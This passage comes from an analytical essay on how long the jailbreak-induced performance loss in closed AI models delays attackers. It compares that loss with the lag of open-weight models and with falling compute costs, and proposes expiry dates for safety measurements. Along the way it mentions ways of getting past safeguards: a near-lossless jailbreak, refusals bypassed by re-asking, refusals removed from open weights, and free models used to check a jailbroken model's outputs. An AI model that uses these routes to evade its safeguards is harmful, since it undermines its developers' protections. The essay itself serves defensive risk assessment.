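| CloningScenarios | 62.7 | 66.7 | 75.8 | Over 129 days |

On these tests, an average jailbreak put the attacker about four months or more behind ordinary users. Jailbreaks caused only part of that gap, because Opus 4.6 was hardly better than Opus 4.5 at ordinary settings.

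Four months is also too long an estimate for the best attackers. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 2% at maximum thinking. If that loss was the same on every benchmark, the jailbroken model would have scored about 90.6% on GPQA Diamond, well above Opus 4.5, so the delay on that benchmark was less than 73 days. This comparison somewhat favors the attacker, because Zhu and colleagues didn't run the older models at maximum thinking.

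The attacker could also have used Kimi K2.5, a free open-weight model released nine days before Opus 4.6. On Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 147.2, a difference too small to show that either is better. Someone with only an average jailbreak might therefore have done about as well by downloading Kimi K2.5 and removing any refusals. However, the index measures general ability, and Kimi K2.5 might be weaker in biology.

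One can also convert a loss in index points into months, but this is less reliable. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a loss of 8 points would equal nearly seven months. Yet in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of 8 points but only four months, probably because the leading models improve in jumps. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the earlier trend. Progress may therefore have sped up, in which case the same loss in points now corresponds to a shorter delay.

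### How far behind the free models are

The loss can delay an attacker only until an open-weight model reaches the same ability, provided that model has the relevant knowledge and its refusals are easy to remove. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore limits how much protection a closed model's degradation can provide.

The most recent estimate is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on a general index, meaning that a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. When the Kimi weights came out on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops. A cautious defender should plan around the lag on release day, since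 the next release could come at any time. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but an attacker can't jailbreak a model that nobody outside the company can use.

The lag also depends on which ability is measured. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, it was nearly seven months behind. During most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in cybersecurity, but only one from December 2025 in overall ability.

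Later in 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer lag in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3, the newer version. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. These tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing, so a defender should use an estimate for the ability the attacker wants rather than a general average.

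The invented company's model passed the dangerous score of 70 five months ago. If the loss stays constant, an attacked copy would pass 70 five months from now, so the company might claim a delay of ten months. But if free models are four months behind and improve at the same rate, the best one already scores 72 and passed 70 a month ago, which limits the delay to four months.

### Better alternatives and better tools

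In the earlier inequality, an attack is pointless if V(a) − C(a) is less than A, the value of the best alternative. Better free models raise A, which makes the attack less attractive. But attackers can also use those models to repair damage and check answers, which raises V(a) or lowers C(a).

Suppose the best free model scores 55 and the attacked chatbot scores 62, which gives the attacker an advantage of 7 points. A new free model then scores 60 and can also catch some of the chatbot's mistakes, which raises the attacked score to 70 and the advantage to 10 points. If free models later reach 78, and careful checking raises the attacked chatbot almost to its normal score of 80, the advantage shrinks to just under 2 points. Attacks may therefore become more worthwhile before they become less so. The middle period could be the most dangerous for the company, because free models can then help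 correct the chatbot's mistakes but are not yet good enough to replace it.

Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run than closed ones. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the short tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per version. An attacker who wants to do the same may have little reason to jailbreak a closed model.

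### When checking becomes affordable

An attacker can afford more attempts, repairs and checks as AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. It falls faster for mathematics (16-fold to 19-fold) and slower for games and puzzles (7-fold to 10-fold). The decline also slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A checking tool that only the best model can provide today may therefore become cheap very quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

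These rates can put a date on protections that rely on expensive checks. If c is the cost of a check today, p is the chance that an answer is right, G is the value of a right answer and r is the yearly fall in price, checking starts to pay after

ln(c / pG) / ln r years

In the earlier example of decoy answers, a right answer was worth 10 and a check cost 2. Suppose the decoys work so well that only 5% of answers are right. An attacker then needs 20 checks on average to find a right one. Those checks cost 40, so the protection holds by a wide margin. Checking becomes profitable once a check costs less than 0.5. That takes about six and a half months if prices fall 13-fold a year, and about ten months if they fall 5-fold.

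This applies only if an AI can do the checking. The price of laboratory work doesn't fall 13-fold a year, so a protection could last much longer if only an experiment can expose its decoys. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A check that a person has to confirm will get cheaper more slowly than one a program can finish alone.

### Reasons for optimism

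Some losses may last. In Zhu and colleagues' preliminary test of agents, jailbreaks reduced performance far more on long tasks than on single questions. Small losses can compound over many steps. For example, AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps. If a jailbreak lowered the chance of completing each step by 2%, and every step had to succeed, the chance of completing all 32 would fall by about 48%.

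By the same arithmetic, if better models reduced the loss per step to 0.5%, the total loss would fall to about 15%. The calculation also ignores agents' ability to notice mistakes and try again. Long tasks may keep the loss high for longer, but a defender can't assume it will stay high.

Defenders can also use better models to find weaknesses, build better filters and test their own safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

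Even a temporary loss can help if defenders use the time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a chance for defenders to prepare before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Four months may be long enough to fix many known software flaws. It is probably too short to develop and stockpile a new vaccine, so the same delay helps less in biology than in cybersecurity.

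### Setting an expiry date

A defender should give each measurement an expiry date, after which nobody may rely on it without repeating the test. To set that date, the defender can reasonably take the earliest date on which the attacked model could plausibly become dangerous and subtract the time needed to repeat the test and respond.

In the company's more cautious projection, the attacked model reaches the dangerous score in two and a half months. If testing and strengthening the safeguards takes a month, the company can safely rely on the measurement for only six weeks. If that work takes three months, the company can't safely rely on the measurement at all.

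Some events should trigger a new test before the expiry date:

- The developer releases a new model, or lets an existing one think for longer.
- Someone finds an attack that gets past the safeguards with less damage.
- A better free model appears, since attackers can use it as a replacement or as a tool.
- The developer changes the safeguards or what customers can send to the model.

The last of these can also improve the defender's position. For example, when Anthropic stopped letting customers write the beginning of a reply, it closed a channel that had helped people copy models.

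An expiry date is less useful for an asset that has left the defender's control, such as a posted picture or a model's published weights. The loss then has to last as long as the asset needs protection. An artist who wants to protect a style for ten years can't rely on a test against this year's image models.

### Counting the loss as one layer

Developers usually combine several safeguards. Multiplying their effects assumes that the attacks that beat the filter degrade the model's answers as much as attacks usually do. Under that assumption, if a filter stops 90% of attacks and a jailbreak halves the value of the answers that get through, the attacker keeps only 5% of the model's value. But the strongest attack on Opus 4.6 nearly always got past the filter and degraded the answers very little, so by the same multiplication the attacker would keep about 90%.

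Sometimes the loss depends on another safeguard, such as a filter that blocks the attacks that degrade the model least, or a monitor that forces an agent to work in cipher. The loss should then count only as an extra layer, because much of it may disappear if that safeguard fails. The same applies when the evidence for the loss is an average over many attacks or comes from an older model. In these cases, the developer can mention the loss but shouldn't lower its estimate of the risk because of it.

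A defender can rely more on the loss when it comes from missing knowledge or from errors that only slow physical tests can reveal. Even then, the testers must have tried to remove the protection while preserving the asset's value, and the defender must be able to repeat the test and respond before the measurement is out of date.
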